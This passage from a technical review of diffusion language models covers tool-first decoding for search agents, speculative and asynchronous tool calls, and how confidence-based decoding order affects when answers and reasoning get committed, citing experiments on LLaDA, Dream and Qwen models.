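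Training should help too, because a masked-diffusion model learns to fill gaps from whatever is visible. Liu and colleagues show that the training objective for block diffusion can include every combination of masked blocks, and they argue that the network therefore learns valid predictions for all of them. But their derivation masks whole blocks, while tool-first decoding depends on gaps inside one block. Some patterns included in the objective can also come up rarely in training.

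The pattern that P-ReAct needs is in fact rare. Take a block with 90 tokens of reasoning and 30 tokens of call. With the usual random masking rate, the chance that all the reasoning is masked while some of the call is visible is

1/91 − 1/121 ≈ 0.0027

or about one training example in 370. The model does get some practice at continuing a call with no reasoning on the page, but very little.

*DLLM-Searcher* proposes that each decoding step is a form of latent reasoning, but this remains a conjecture because the paper measured only the agent's accuracy. A more direct test would be to stop the call positions from attending to the blank reasoning positions, or to vary the number of blank positions, and see whether the queries get worse.

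### The test on autoregressive models

The team also prompted three autoregressive Qwen3 models, with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, to write the tool call before the reasoning. All three lost notably more accuracy on the multi-step questions than DLLM-Searcher did under P-ReAct. The largest has many times the parameters of any SDAR model, so size alone did not make up for the lack of reasoning before the call.

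The comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training. The diffusion model had learned the search task from thousands of transcripts and then had preference training on its own call-first attempts, while the Qwen3 models only received new instructions. The Qwen3 models had also been trained to reason before acting, so the new instructions moved them away from their usual format.

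A fairer test would be to train both Qwen3-8B and SDAR-8B on search transcripts with the call moved ahead of the reasoning. SDAR-8B is a diffusion model converted from Qwen3-8B, and it belongs to the family that DLLM-Searcher uses. Liu and colleagues have already trained both models on the same chemistry transcripts for the same number of epochs, though with the reasoning first. If Qwen3-8B still lost much more accuracy than SDAR-8B with the call first, the architecture would be the likely cause.

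### How much does an autoregressive model know before it reasons?

Work on speculative tool calls, in which an agent guesses its next call early, provides some evidence on this. In *SPORK* (2026), which introduced the scheme that the ETA study later tested, Bai, Lv and colleagues forced Qwen3-32B to write a tool call at the start of its reasoning and compared it with the call the model finally made. Across five benchmarks, the early guess had the right tool name in 74.6 to 99.6 per cent of cases, but exactly the right arguments in only 7.6 to 83.9 per cent.

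The high scores for names are less impressive than they look. The 99.6 per cent comes from HotpotQA, where the agent had only one tool. The 74.6 per cent is more informative because it comes from customer-service tasks with 30 tools across two domains.

A call's arguments can depend heavily on the reasoning. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, Bai and colleagues forced a call at several points in the reasoning. The arguments matched exactly in 7.6 per cent of cases at the start, 61.0 per cent after four fifths of the reasoning and 97.5 per cent at the end. Exact matching is a strict test for search queries, since two wordings may find the same page. Even so, the rise suggests that the model settles much of a query while it reasons.

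Training can make some of that knowledge available before the reasoning. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen models to predict their own next call from the text before the turn's reasoning. They first trained the models on successful transcripts, then alternated reinforcement learning between the task and the prediction. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-4B's predictions that had the tool's name and all arguments correct.

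| Tasks | Only prompted | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 23.2 | 37.8 | 55.2 |
| MuSiQue | 26.4 | 40.9 | 58.4 |
| Airline service | 35.6 | 51.2 | 68.0 |
| Retail service | 39.7 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| Average, including a fifth set | 29.1 | 44.1 | 61.2 |

Average task success stayed about level, at 26.4 per cent before training and 27.7 per cent after. The skill carried over to other kinds of task, but with lower task success. For example, a model trained on search questions became better at predicting its calls in airline service, from 35.6 to 45.6 per cent, but its success on those tasks fell from 21.6 to 17.6 per cent.

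These figures measure how often an early guess agrees with the model's later call. Neither team measured how often the answer was correct when the model had to keep its early call, as a tool-first agent would. If training can double the share of exact matches, a test that only prompts the autoregressive models probably overstates how much they must lose. It is still unknown whether they lose more than a diffusion model after equal training.

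### Working while a tool runs

An autoregressive agent can also reason first, send its call and then do other work while it waits for the result. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called AsyncFC. When the model makes a call, the program starts the tool and immediately returns a placeholder. The model carries on and can use the placeholder as an argument in another call. For example, it could look up a customer's address and request a delivery price to that address before the lookup has finished. A scheduler holds the second call until the address arrives. If the model can't continue without a result, it calls a function that waits for it.

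The scheduler runs the tools one at a time in the order of the calls unless developers have declared which data each tool reads and changes. If a call fails, the program cancels every call that depends on it but no others.

On web-search questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool calls, AsyncFC made GPT-4o 1.26 times as fast, and accuracy went from 54.8 to 53.2 per cent. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, it made an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol 1.40 times as fast, and the share of problems solved went from 79.0 to 79.3 per cent. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant. The steps of one web-search question mostly depend on each other, so Feng and colleagues joined the questions in pairs to give the model something else to do. An agent with a single question would probably speed up less.

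*AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle several tasks with delayed results, is less encouraging. Performance dropped clearly when results came late, especially when a model continued a task before the result it needed had arrived. The scheduler in AsyncFC prevents many such mistakes by making dependent calls wait, which may explain the difference.

Asynchronous calling avoids wrong guesses because the model reasons before it makes each call. Feng and colleagues even recommend it for actions such as booking tickets or sending emails, where the agent can often continue without the result. But asynchronous calling can't shorten the wait when the model's next thought depends on a call's result.

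### Guessing the call early

Speculative execution saves time in those cases by starting the tool before the model has finished reasoning. The guessed call can come from a small, fast model, as in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), or from the agent's own model. Bai and colleagues compared the two and found that, on the customer-service tasks, Qwen3-32B guessed its own arguments exactly in 79.2 per cent of cases, while the smaller Qwen3-4B guessed them exactly in 59.0 per cent. On HotpotQA the figures were 29.6 and 16.1 per cent.

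SPORK runs an early guess only if the model gives a probability of at least 0.9 to every token of the tool's name after the opening quotation mark. Otherwise it tries again further into the reasoning. With this rule, SPORK could use an early result in 37 per cent of the tool-calling turns on GAIA, compared with 22 per cent without the rule. Each guess takes only about 0.35 seconds because the copy reuses the computation already done for the prompt. Even a rejected guess typically shares its first 18 tokens with the real call, and the software can use those tokens to write the real call faster.

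The table compares the measured savings with those of P-ReAct. The tasks and models differ, so it shows only the rough size of each effect.

| Method | Tasks | Time saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-ReAct | Multi-step web questions | 13–22% | Small, in both directions |
| AsyncFC | Web search, questions in pairs | 21% | −1.6 points |
| AsyncFC | Software problems | 29% | +0.3 points |
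| SPORK, Qwen3-32B | GAIA, median question | 10% | Within 1 point |
| SPORK, Qwen3-32B | GAIA, 95th percentile of time | 18% | Within 1 point |
| SPORK, Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA, 95th percentile of time | 6% | +1.5 points |

Speculation can also slow an agent down. With the thinking mode off, SPORK ran at 0.79 times the normal speed on the customer-service tasks, because the model reached its real call before the guess could help. The ETA study found no gain from SPORK on similar tasks even with thinking on, but its agent spent very little time waiting for tools. Bai and colleagues measured tools taking up 16 per cent of the running time, so eliminating that wait entirely could make an agent up to 1.19 times as fast, not counting the time spent guessing.

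The share of correct guesses is a poor guide to the time saved. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, half of the tool calls took less than 1.2 seconds, while the slowest 5 per cent took 70 seconds or more. Calls averaged 8.9 seconds, but a correct guess saved only about one second of waiting. Ji and colleagues report only how often their predictions matched, so their gains may yield much smaller time savings.

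### What happens to a wrong guess?

SPORK discards the result of any guess that doesn't exactly match the model's later call. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a similar system, hides the early call and its effects from the agent until the agent makes the same call itself and the program has validated the result.

Discarding a result is enough only if the tool has changed nothing. Bai and colleagues therefore speculate only on tools that a list marks as read-only, and Ji and colleagues make the same assumption. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) also allows an early call if the corrected call would overwrite its effect, as when both write to the same database record, or if the program can hold the effect back and drop it after a wrong guess. *AOSpec* (2026) runs early calls in isolated copies of the environment and excludes any whose effects it can't isolate. *Speculative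 Actions* (2025) allows later repairs, such as a refund, but a refund doesn't undo everything that a wrong order may have set off. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) holds sensitive calls until the agent has confirmed them.

P-ReAct never discards a call, so it wastes no searches and doesn't need to write the call twice, but it also has nothing to check the call against. A diffusion agent could add a check by masking the call again once the reasoning is complete, predicting it with the reasoning visible, and searching again if the query has changed. In the earlier example with a 0.9-second search, writing the call again would take 0.6 seconds and cut the saving per turn from 0.9 seconds to 0.3. Scoring the existing call against the finished reasoning in a single pass would be faster, although it might miss some mistakes. Either check would be useful for searches but not for an email,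 which would already have been sent.

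## Left to itself, does a diffusion model settle the answer or the reasoning first?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the decoder commits the answer or the reasoning first without P-ReAct's bias towards the tool call. Both rely mainly on mathematics problems, where the final answer resembles a tool call in that it is a short piece of text that depends on a much longer one.

### Asking for the answer at the top of the page

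An autoregressive model has to write text in the order it appears on the page, but a diffusion model could leave an answer at the top blank until it has filled in the reasoning below. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens by giving models the same problems with the answer placed either before or after the reasoning.

The paper's own test, ReasonOrderQA, has 1,000 problems. Each contains a formula and, buried in about 1,000 tokens of filler, the three or four numbers it uses. The model has to list the numbers, explain the calculation and give the answer. LLaDA worked on a single canvas of 256 positions and committed one token per step.

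With the reasoning printed first, Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, got 91.8 per cent right and LLaDA 69.0. With the answer printed first, Qwen fell to 29.4 per cent and LLaDA only to 57.3. (The paper's abstract puts the diffusion models' largest relative drop at 14 per cent, but this one is 17.)

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's confidence. The model assigns a lower probability to answers that take more work, so low-confidence remasking leaves them masked while the model fills in easier tokens. It can then finish the reasoning before the answer, even though the reasoning appears later in the text. Mean confidence in the answer tokens was about 0.99 on the easiest problems and 0.55 on the hardest. The table shows when LLaDA completed the answer in outputs that put the answer before the reasoning.

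| Formula | Share of problems | Answer complete at step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 24% | 10 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 39% | 13 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 26% | 63 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 11% | 203 | 1% |

The researchers also made LLaDA fill the canvas strictly from left to right. It then completed the answer by about step 13 at every level, and its accuracy with the answer first fell from 57.3 to 47.2 per cent. Ordering by confidence therefore added about ten points. But 47.2 is still far above Qwen's 29.4, so delaying the answer can't fully explain LLaDA's advantage. LLaDA may benefit from the extra computation over blank positions, or the two models may just differ in their training.

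The waiting also affects fewer problems than the averages suggest. The two easiest formulas make up 63 per cent of the test and supply roughly four fifths of LLaDA's correct answers. On those formulas, LLaDA had completed the answer by about step 13, when it could have written hardly any reasoning. On the hardest formula, it waited much longer and got one of 109 problems right. Longer answers may account for some of that wait. The hardest formula typically gives a six-digit number and the easiest a two-digit one, and the researchers counted an answer as complete only once its last token was visible. The best support for their explanation comes from (X + Y) × Z, where the accuracy of LLaDA's running guess rose from about 25 per cent at step 20 to about 35 per cent by the end.

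### When the answer doesn't wait

The mechanism works only when there is a clear difference in confidence between the answer and the reasoning. According to Yu and colleagues, finding the numbers in X + Y − Z and combining them are about equally hard for LLaDA, so the answer isn't delayed. LLaDA's running guess stopped improving at around step 20, and it could not correct any mistakes it had committed by then.

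A long canvas also weakens the effect. With 64 positions, LLaDA's predictions contained the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps, and its answers kept improving afterwards. With 256 positions, it needed 20 to 87 steps to find the numbers, and most of the later improvement disappeared. The researchers suspect that the model is worse at telling easy tokens from hard ones when it predicts many at once. This is a drawback because tasks that need long reasoning also need a long canvas.

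Dream was more sensitive than LLaDA to the answer's position. Moving the answer to the top lowered Dream's score on GSM8K by 46 points, compared with 2 for LLaDA and 67 for Qwen. Dream's losses were smaller on ReasonOrderQA (16 points) and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems (11 points). A model that can fill positions in any order evidently won't always use that ability well, and Yu and colleagues suspect that Dream retained some of the behavior of the autoregressive model it was derived from.

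### Logging when each token becomes permanent

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, left the answer in its usual place after the reasoning and recorded the step at which the decoder committed each token. They ran LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with added preference training. The standard canvas had 512 positions, and the decoder suppressed end tokens to keep responses from being cut short.

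Their main measure is the order gap:

order gap = t* − τ

Here t* is the median time at which the answer tokens commit and τ is the median time for the reasoning printed before them, both as fractions of the run. A negative gap makes the response answer-first. They also measure backfill, the share of the reasoning that commits after the answer:

backfill = reasoning positions committed after t* ÷ all reasoning positions

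For LLaDA-8B on MATH-500, t* was 0.229 and τ was 0.501. In a 512-step run, that puts the answer at about step 117 and the middle of the reasoning at about step 257. By this measure, 73.9 per cent of responses were answer-first, and backfill was 77 per cent.

To test whether this order did any harm, Yeom and colleagues used a rule called frontier gating, which lets the decoder choose only among the 16 positions starting at the left-most blank. The network still predicts the whole canvas, and the number of tokens committed per step stays the same. Gating eliminated answer-first responses and raised accuracy from 27.5 to 35.6 per cent, a gain of 8.1 points with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 12.6.

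In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) had already reported LLaDA writing answers before the reasoning. The model scored 53.4 per cent on GSM8K when it could fill 128 positions in any order, and 78.0 per cent when it filled them in blocks of 32. Premature end tokens caused some of that loss, so the later experiment, which suppressed end tokens, is the cleaner test.

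Yeom and colleagues tried gating with windows from 1 to 128 positions wide. All beat unrestricted decoding, but accuracy did not rise steadily as the answer moved later, so delaying the answer doesn't by itself explain why gating helps.

### Room on the canvas

The benefit of gating depended heavily on canvas length. The table shows backfill under unrestricted decoding on MATH-500, with the accuracy gain from gating in brackets.

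| Canvas | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% (+9.3) | 84% (+13.0) | 2% (+3.2) |
| 512 | 77% (+8.1) | 80% (+6.9) | 2% (+2.4) |
| 768 | 46% (+1.2) | not tested | not tested |
| 1,024 | 2% (+0.4) | 6% (+4.9) | 1% (+5.3) |

With gating, LLaDA-8B wrote about 480 positions of reasoning on both the 512 and the 1,024 canvas, so a full solution seems to need nearly all of a 512 canvas. When LLaDA commits the answer early on a 512 canvas, it has written only about 110 positions of reasoning, and it fills most of the remaining space with text that can no longer change the answer. This was less common on the longest canvas, but 43 per cent of LLaDA-8B's responses there still had a backfill of at least 10 per cent.

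Dream hardly backfilled at any length, so gating must have helped it in some other way, if it helped at all. At 1,024 positions, 54 of its unrestricted responses ran to the end of the canvas, and all of them were wrong. Excluding such responses, none of Dream's three gains is clearly different from zero.

A longer canvas helped here but hurt on ReasonOrderQA, probably because the two studies ran into opposite problems. Solutions to competition problems can fill 500 positions, so a canvas can be too short for them. The ReasonOrderQA calculations fit in a few lines, so 64 positions were enough and most of the 256 were surplus.

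### How far do the two studies disagree?

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, LLaDA completed its MATH-500 answers between steps 49 and 73 of 256 (19 to 29 per cent of the way through), depending on difficulty. Yeom and colleagues found 23 per cent. The answers settled at about the same point in both studies, although one team placed the answer at the top of the output and the other at the bottom.

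The teams compared that time with different things. Left-to-right decoding completes an answer placed at the top by about step 13, so an answer completed at step 73 is late by comparison. But the model has committed at most 73 tokens by then, so most of the reasoning is still unwritten unless it is very short. Yu and colleagues tested whether accuracy held up when they changed the page order. Yeom and colleagues kept the page order, changed which positions the model could commit, and compared when the answer and the reasoning settled.

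The findings on difficulty are harder to reconcile. Yeom and colleagues found that answer-first responses were more common on harder problems, the opposite of what we would expect if models settle hard answers later. The share rose from 36.4 per cent at the easiest MATH-500 level to 92.2 per cent at the hardest, and from 4.5 to 41.1 per cent across GSM8K problems of increasing length. The timing of the answer changed little. The share probably rose because hard problems need more reasoning, so the middle of the reasoning comes later and an answer that arrives at the usual time is more often ahead of it. Neither team tested this explanation. *Thinking Out of Order* does have some support from *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025), which reports that diffusion models move towards step-by-step, left-to-right decoding on complex tasks.

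The kind of problem matters too. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, where LLaDA had plenty of room to respond, it mostly reasoned before answering, and only 15.9 per cent of its responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised that share to 24.5 per cent, although the phrase is presumably meant to encourage reasoning first. Gating helped answer-first responses most, correcting 59.5 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 16.4 per cent of the other wrong responses. The problems that drew answer-first responses may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the order caused the mistakes.

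Dream lost 46 points on GSM8K when the answer was moved to the top of the output, yet it rarely committed an answer early when the answer was at the bottom. Both results would follow if Dream tends to fill the start of the output first. *MDPO* found this tendency on mathematics problems, where Dream gives higher confidence to earlier positions, while LLaDA gives it to both ends. LLaDA's confidence at the far end would also help to explain why it commits final answers early.

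These tendencies vary with the task. *dQwen3.5* (2026) scored decoding order on programming problems, where 1 is strictly left to right and 0.5 is random. LLaDA scored 0.932 and Dream 0.884, so both decoded mostly left to right. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) likewise describes LLaDA as nearly left-to-right and Dream as more flexible. A program has no short final answer that a model could write early, which may be why frontier gating made no significant difference on the two programming sets that Yeom and colleagues tried. A tool call is more like a numerical answer, because it is short and separate from the text that supports it.

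### A slot laid out in advance

No published experiment isolates the effect of laying out a tool call in advance, as P-ReAct does, but Yeom and colleagues ran a similar test with a slot reserved for the answer. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with options A to D. At the start, the canvas held the label "Reasoning:" and 280 blanks, then the label "Final answer:" and one blank for the letter.

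All three models filled the slot almost at once. LLaDA-8B did so at about step 6 of 281, and LLaDA-1.5 and Dream at about step 2. Dream had waited until 42 per cent of the way through its ordinary MATH-500 responses, so a model that normally reasons first can answer first when the place for the answer is marked. (The tasks were different too, so the slot may not account for the whole change.)

The researchers then blocked the slot until step 140, halfway through the run. Blocking any position might alter the result, so for comparison they separately blocked one reasoning position for just as long, choosing one that the model would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

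| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Advantage of delaying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 13.9 points |

This is the best evidence so far that committing a conclusion early can itself cause errors. Only the timing of one position changed, and all three models improved. For LLaDA-8B, the delay turned 4.5 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and 1.2 per cent from right to wrong. The control matched the timing of the delayed token but not its importance, so delaying another influential token might also have helped. Dream's large gain is hard to interpret because nobody knows why its accuracy was so low to begin with.

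The small loss for the two LLaDA models is encouraging for tool-first decoding, as is LLaDA-8B's ability to choose the right option 86.7 per cent of the time with almost no reasoning written. But it only had to pick from four numbers, three of which came from unrelated problems. When asked for only the answer to ordinary GSM8K questions, it got 45.7 per cent right, compared with 87.4 per cent when it reasoned step by step under frontier gating. Tool-call arguments are usually open-ended, like the answers to those questions. A call also has many tokens that must fit together, whereas the answer slot held one letter. Writing the call early could therefore lower accuracy by well over two points.

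### Waiting can also hurt

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) delayed LLaDA-8B's conclusion on a different task and got the opposite result. The model read a claim and the evidence about it, then returned a verdict and a short justification in JSON. It settled the verdict within the first few steps, whichever field came first in the JSON. Accuracy was 86.2 per cent with the verdict first and 89.0 per cent with the justification first.

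Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had written a set share of the justification. A delay of 25 per cent made no real difference, since the model spent most of that time on brackets and field names. With a delay of 50 per cent, accuracy fell to 79.2 per cent, and with a delay of 90 per cent, it fell to 71.9 per cent. The model often had the right verdict early and then dropped it as it wrote the justification.

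The justifications seem to have been the problem. LLaDA got 97.1 per cent of verdicts right when Devasier supplied justifications written by people, but only 57.3 per cent when he supplied ones that the model had written to fit a wrong verdict. So the verdict depends on the reasoning next to it, and bad reasoning can overturn a good first guess. In arithmetic, the written steps supply intermediate results that the model needs, but here the evidence was already in the prompt, so a justification of about 48 tokens could introduce mistakes while adding little useful information.

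Many search queries are probably more like the fact-checking task, while working out a refund from a fare, a fee and a date is more like arithmetic. If so, the best time to commit a tool call will depend on the tool, and perhaps on the individual call.

### Does the model know the answer before it has finished?

A token can settle well before it commits: the model's best guess for a blank position may stop changing many steps before the position is filled. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported that LLaDA had the right answer by the halfway point on up to 97 per cent of GSM8K problems and 99 per cent of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A summary by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen repeats these figures but does not specify how the decoder chose which positions to fill.

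The 97 per cent comes from filling positions in random order. With low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32, the figure was 24.2 per cent. Placing the label "Answer:" near the end of the canvas raised it to 75.8 per cent. A quarter of the way through decoding, the figure was 59.7 per cent with the label and 7.9 per cent without it. Marking out a place for the answer thus makes the model reach the right answer earlier, as well as commit earlier, which is a point in favour of laying out a tool call in advance.

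Li and colleagues counted only the problems that LLaDA eventually got right, and they recorded when the right answer first became its top guess, even if that guess later changed. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely an early guess is to be correct. Estimating that would also require counting the early guesses that were wrong.

Their decoder, Prophet, is a more practical test. At each step it finds the score gap between the top two candidates at each answer position and averages these gaps. Once the average passes a threshold, Prophet fills every remaining blank on the canvas in one pass. The threshold starts high and drops twice during the run, so stopping early requires a larger average gap than stopping late. On GSM8K, LLaDA with Prophet stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average and scored 77.9 per cent, compared with 77.1 for the full run. Prophet skipped fewer steps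 on code, and on one programming set the speed-up was only 1.2 times.

Prophet works on GSM8K partly because wrong answers there tend to keep changing, often until the last fifth of the run, and so rarely trigger an early stop. But wrong answers can also settle early. In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) measured when LaViDa, a diffusion model that also takes images, settled its answers to multiple-choice questions. On one reasoning set, 98.5 per cent of the reasoning was still blank when correct answers settled and 97.1 per cent when incorrect ones did, so an early, stable answer was no sign of a correct one.

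On a visual search test, block length affected how much of the reasoning LaViDa had written when its answer settled. With a single block of 128 positions, the answer settled at step 6 of 64, when 89.4 per cent of the reasoning was still blank, and committed at step 24. With blocks of 8, only 1.7 per cent was blank at that point. Accuracy fell slightly with the shorter blocks, from 41.9 to 39.8 per cent, because more responses lacked a usable answer. Among those that had one, accuracy rose a little. A developer who wants the reasoning first can get it just by using short blocks.

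### A call that waits for half the reasoning

An agent may not have to choose between the two extremes. Suppose the model writes part of its reasoning, then the call, and then the rest while the tool runs. If R₁ is the time for the reasoning before the call and R₂ the time for the reasoning after it, the turn takes

R₁ + C + max(R₂, W)

with C and W as before. In the earlier example (1.8 seconds of reasoning, 0.6 for the call and 0.9 for the search), sending the call halfway through the reasoning gives 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.4 seconds, exactly what P-ReAct needs when it sends the call at the start. The delay is free as long as the remaining reasoning takes at least as long as the tool. With a search of 1.8 seconds or more, every moment of delay would lengthen the turn.

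Nobody has tried this with real tool calls, and the fact-checking results suggest that one fixed delay would not suit every task. *Thinking Inside the Mask* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases the delay on the model's confidence instead. The method separates the reasoning from the answer, keeps the answer masked until the model's average confidence in it reaches a threshold, and then fills it in a single step. Accuracy on GSM8K improved by up to 17 per cent, but the method also adds templates for each step of the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to timing. A tool-first agent could use a similar threshold to decide when to begin the call, though it would do better to write the call one token at a time, as DLLM-Searcher does, than to fill it in a single step.

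## What goes wrong when confidence decides the order?

A model can assign high probability to a token before it has worked out what that token depends on, so a decoder that waits for high confidence before writing a tool call can still write it too early.

### Several rules with one name

Papers use "confidence-based decoding" for rules that behave differently. Some rank positions by the probability of the top token. Others use the margin, which is the gap between the two most probable tokens, or entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Suppose the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 at one position, and 0.45 and 0.05 at another. Ranking by top probability puts the first position ahead, but ranking by margin puts the second ahead.

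*CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the three scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and Sudoku. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Score | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 32.0 | 33.3 | 26.4 |
| Margin | 35.5 | 36.5 | 29.4 |
| Entropy | 28.9 | 28.8 | 45.8 |

Entropy is the worst of the three scores for both LLaDA models but by far the best for Dream, so a finding about a score on one model may not hold for another model.

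The rules also differ in how many positions they fill per pass. Some fill a fixed number, some fill every position above a threshold, and some keep filling positions until their entropies add up to a set limit.

Another difference appears when the decoder samples tokens at random. Jeon and colleagues contrast two rules, low-confidence remasking and top-probability position selection. Low-confidence remasking draws tokens and keeps only the likeliest of them. Top-probability position selection picks the position with the highest top probability, then accepts whatever token it draws there. Without random sampling, the two rules commit the same tokens in the same order.

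### Writing a digit before its carry

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, used addition to test the effect of decoding order, because it is clear what each digit of a sum depends on. Each column needs the carry from the column to its right. A column whose digits add to 8 or less never passes on a carry, and one whose digits add to 10 or more always does. A column that adds to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one, so a run of such columns can make a digit depend on a column far to its right.

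In 2457 + 3545, the units add up to 12 and produce a carry. The two middle columns each add up to 9 and pass the carry on, so the thousands digit is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and the answer is 6002. A model that writes the thousands digit first, without following the carry, will probably write 5.

Shortcuts of this kind usually work. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance that the nearest w columns don't determine a carry is 10⁻ʷ. For eight columns that is one in 100 million, so training on random sums gives a model almost no incentive to learn the full procedure.

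Kim and No trained very small models (350,000 parameters) on 20,000 additions of 32-digit numbers and had them fill in the 33 answer digits one at a time. They compared the usual random masking with two methods that make training resemble confidence-based decoding. PUMA trains the model on partly filled answers, with positions filled in the order of the model's confidence, highest first. The filled digits are always the correct ones. PAPL masks at random but gives more weight in the loss to tokens the model already predicts well.

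All three methods were at least 99.9 per cent accurate on ordinary sums. The next table shows the percentage of fully correct answers on sums with long runs of digit columns that add up to 9. The first three result columns are for decoding in an order chosen by confidence, and the last two are for filling in the digits from right to left.

| Longest run | Random masking | PUMA | PAPL | PUMA, right to left | PAPL, right to left |
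|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 99.8 | 86.8 | 91.4 | 100 | 94.2 |
| 12 or more | 99.6 | 86.4 | 61.8 | 100 | 72.4 |
| 20 or more | 98.4 | 82.6 | 46.2 | 100 | 58.0 |
| 28 or more | 99.2 | 90.8 | 2.6 | 100 | 3.0 |

The PUMA model can add, but choosing digits by confidence makes it fill them in a bad order. The PAPL model fails in either order. Kim and No think its loss gives too little training signal to the digits that depend on long runs. A PUMA model 26 times as large still got only 73.0 per cent of the hardest sums right.

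The PUMA model's mistakes follow a simple pattern. In 751 cases, it wrote the digit just to the left of a run before any digit in the run. Each time, it predicted the incoming carry from that column's own two digits, using a carry of 1 if they added up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. This carry was correct in 441 cases, and the model got all of those digits right. It got the other 310 wrong. Wrong digits of this kind had an average probability of 0.997, so even a strict confidence threshold would have accepted most of them.

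The first version of the paper tested only small models and argued that confidence-based decoding inherently conflicts with the order that reasoning requires. The current version also tests LLaDA-8B, with four worked examples in the prompt, and the results are milder.

| Order | Ordinary sums | Run of 8 | Run of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 99.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| Right to left | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
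| Random | 95.0 | 56.0 | 48.5 |

Ordering by confidence barely lowers LLaDA's scores on ordinary sums but lowers them by up to about 12 points on hard ones. It still does much better than a random order. The worst failures in the small models came from training that favoured the shortcut.

A tool-first agent writes its call while its reasoning is still blank. Random masking rarely produces this state, with the call partly filled and no reasoning, so training on it directly would give the model more practice. However, that training could also reinforce whatever the model guesses when it has no reasoning to draw on.

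A model's internal state may be a better guide than its confidence to which tokens are ready to be written. Kim and No fitted a simple linear score to LLaDA's hidden states to identify digits whose carry could be read from the neighbouring column. LLaDA solved 179 of 180 long-carry sums when decoding in the order given by that score, compared with 165 when decoding in order of confidence. But the same technique lowered the result for the small model trained by random masking from 175 to 167, so it is not yet reliable.

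### Fewer paths explored

Confidence-based decoding also leaves the most uncertain tokens until late, and these are often the points where the reasoning could go several ways. In *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), Ni, Wang and colleagues argued that this makes repeated attempts at a problem too similar, because by the time the decoder reaches an uncertain token, the surrounding text leaves only one plausible choice. According to Jeon and colleagues, the paper found that left-to-right decoding of the same model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

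Jeon and colleagues accept that finding but attribute most of the loss to low-confidence remasking. Suppose there are m blanks, and the most likely token at each has probability c. If the decoder picks a position before drawing a token, it commits a less likely token with probability 1 − c. Low-confidence remasking draws a token at every blank first, so it commits a less likely token only if none of the m draws is a top token, which has probability (1 − c)ᵐ. With c = 0.1 and 128 blanks, these probabilities are 90 per cent and about one in 720,000.

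LLaDA showed the same pattern, although real positions aren't identical and independent like these. On GSM8K, with a canvas of 128 positions and a high sampling temperature, 37.6 per cent of the tokens it committed were not the top choice when the decoder picked the position first, compared with 0.7 per cent under low-confidence remasking. Picking the position first also brought the chance of solving a problem in up to 64 attempts to about the level of left-to-right decoding. That rule postpones uncertain tokens too, so postponement alone can't explain the loss.

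Jeon and colleagues got a further improvement by making the decoder fill the most uncertain position first and then return to the usual order. Within 64 attempts, this method solved 69.7 per cent of the HumanEval Python problems that a single attempt missed, compared with 54.5 per cent for left-to-right decoding.

When a search agent retries a failed query, low-confidence remasking may produce nearly the same query again. It could also make preference training harder. The DLLM-Searcher team could use only questions with one right attempt and one wrong one, and more varied attempts might have produced more of these questions.

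### Staying close to what is already written

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, found that diffusion models decoding by confidence seldom sketch a program's structure before filling in the details, although this is possible in principle. The researchers generated Python programs with several diffusion models and compared the programs' parse trees, which represent the nesting of functions, loops and branches. Programs written in order of confidence were very similar in structure to those the same model wrote from left to right. Programs written in random order were less similar, so other valid structures did exist.

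Kim and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about where a token belongs. A model may be nearly sure that a function needs a fallback `return False`, but not know which line it should go on. If three lines each give `return` a probability of 0.3, the total is 0.9, yet the decoder will prefer the next word of the current line at 0.7. The researchers measure the effect with a localisation score:

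localisation = highest probability of the token at any one blank ÷ sum of its probabilities over all blanks

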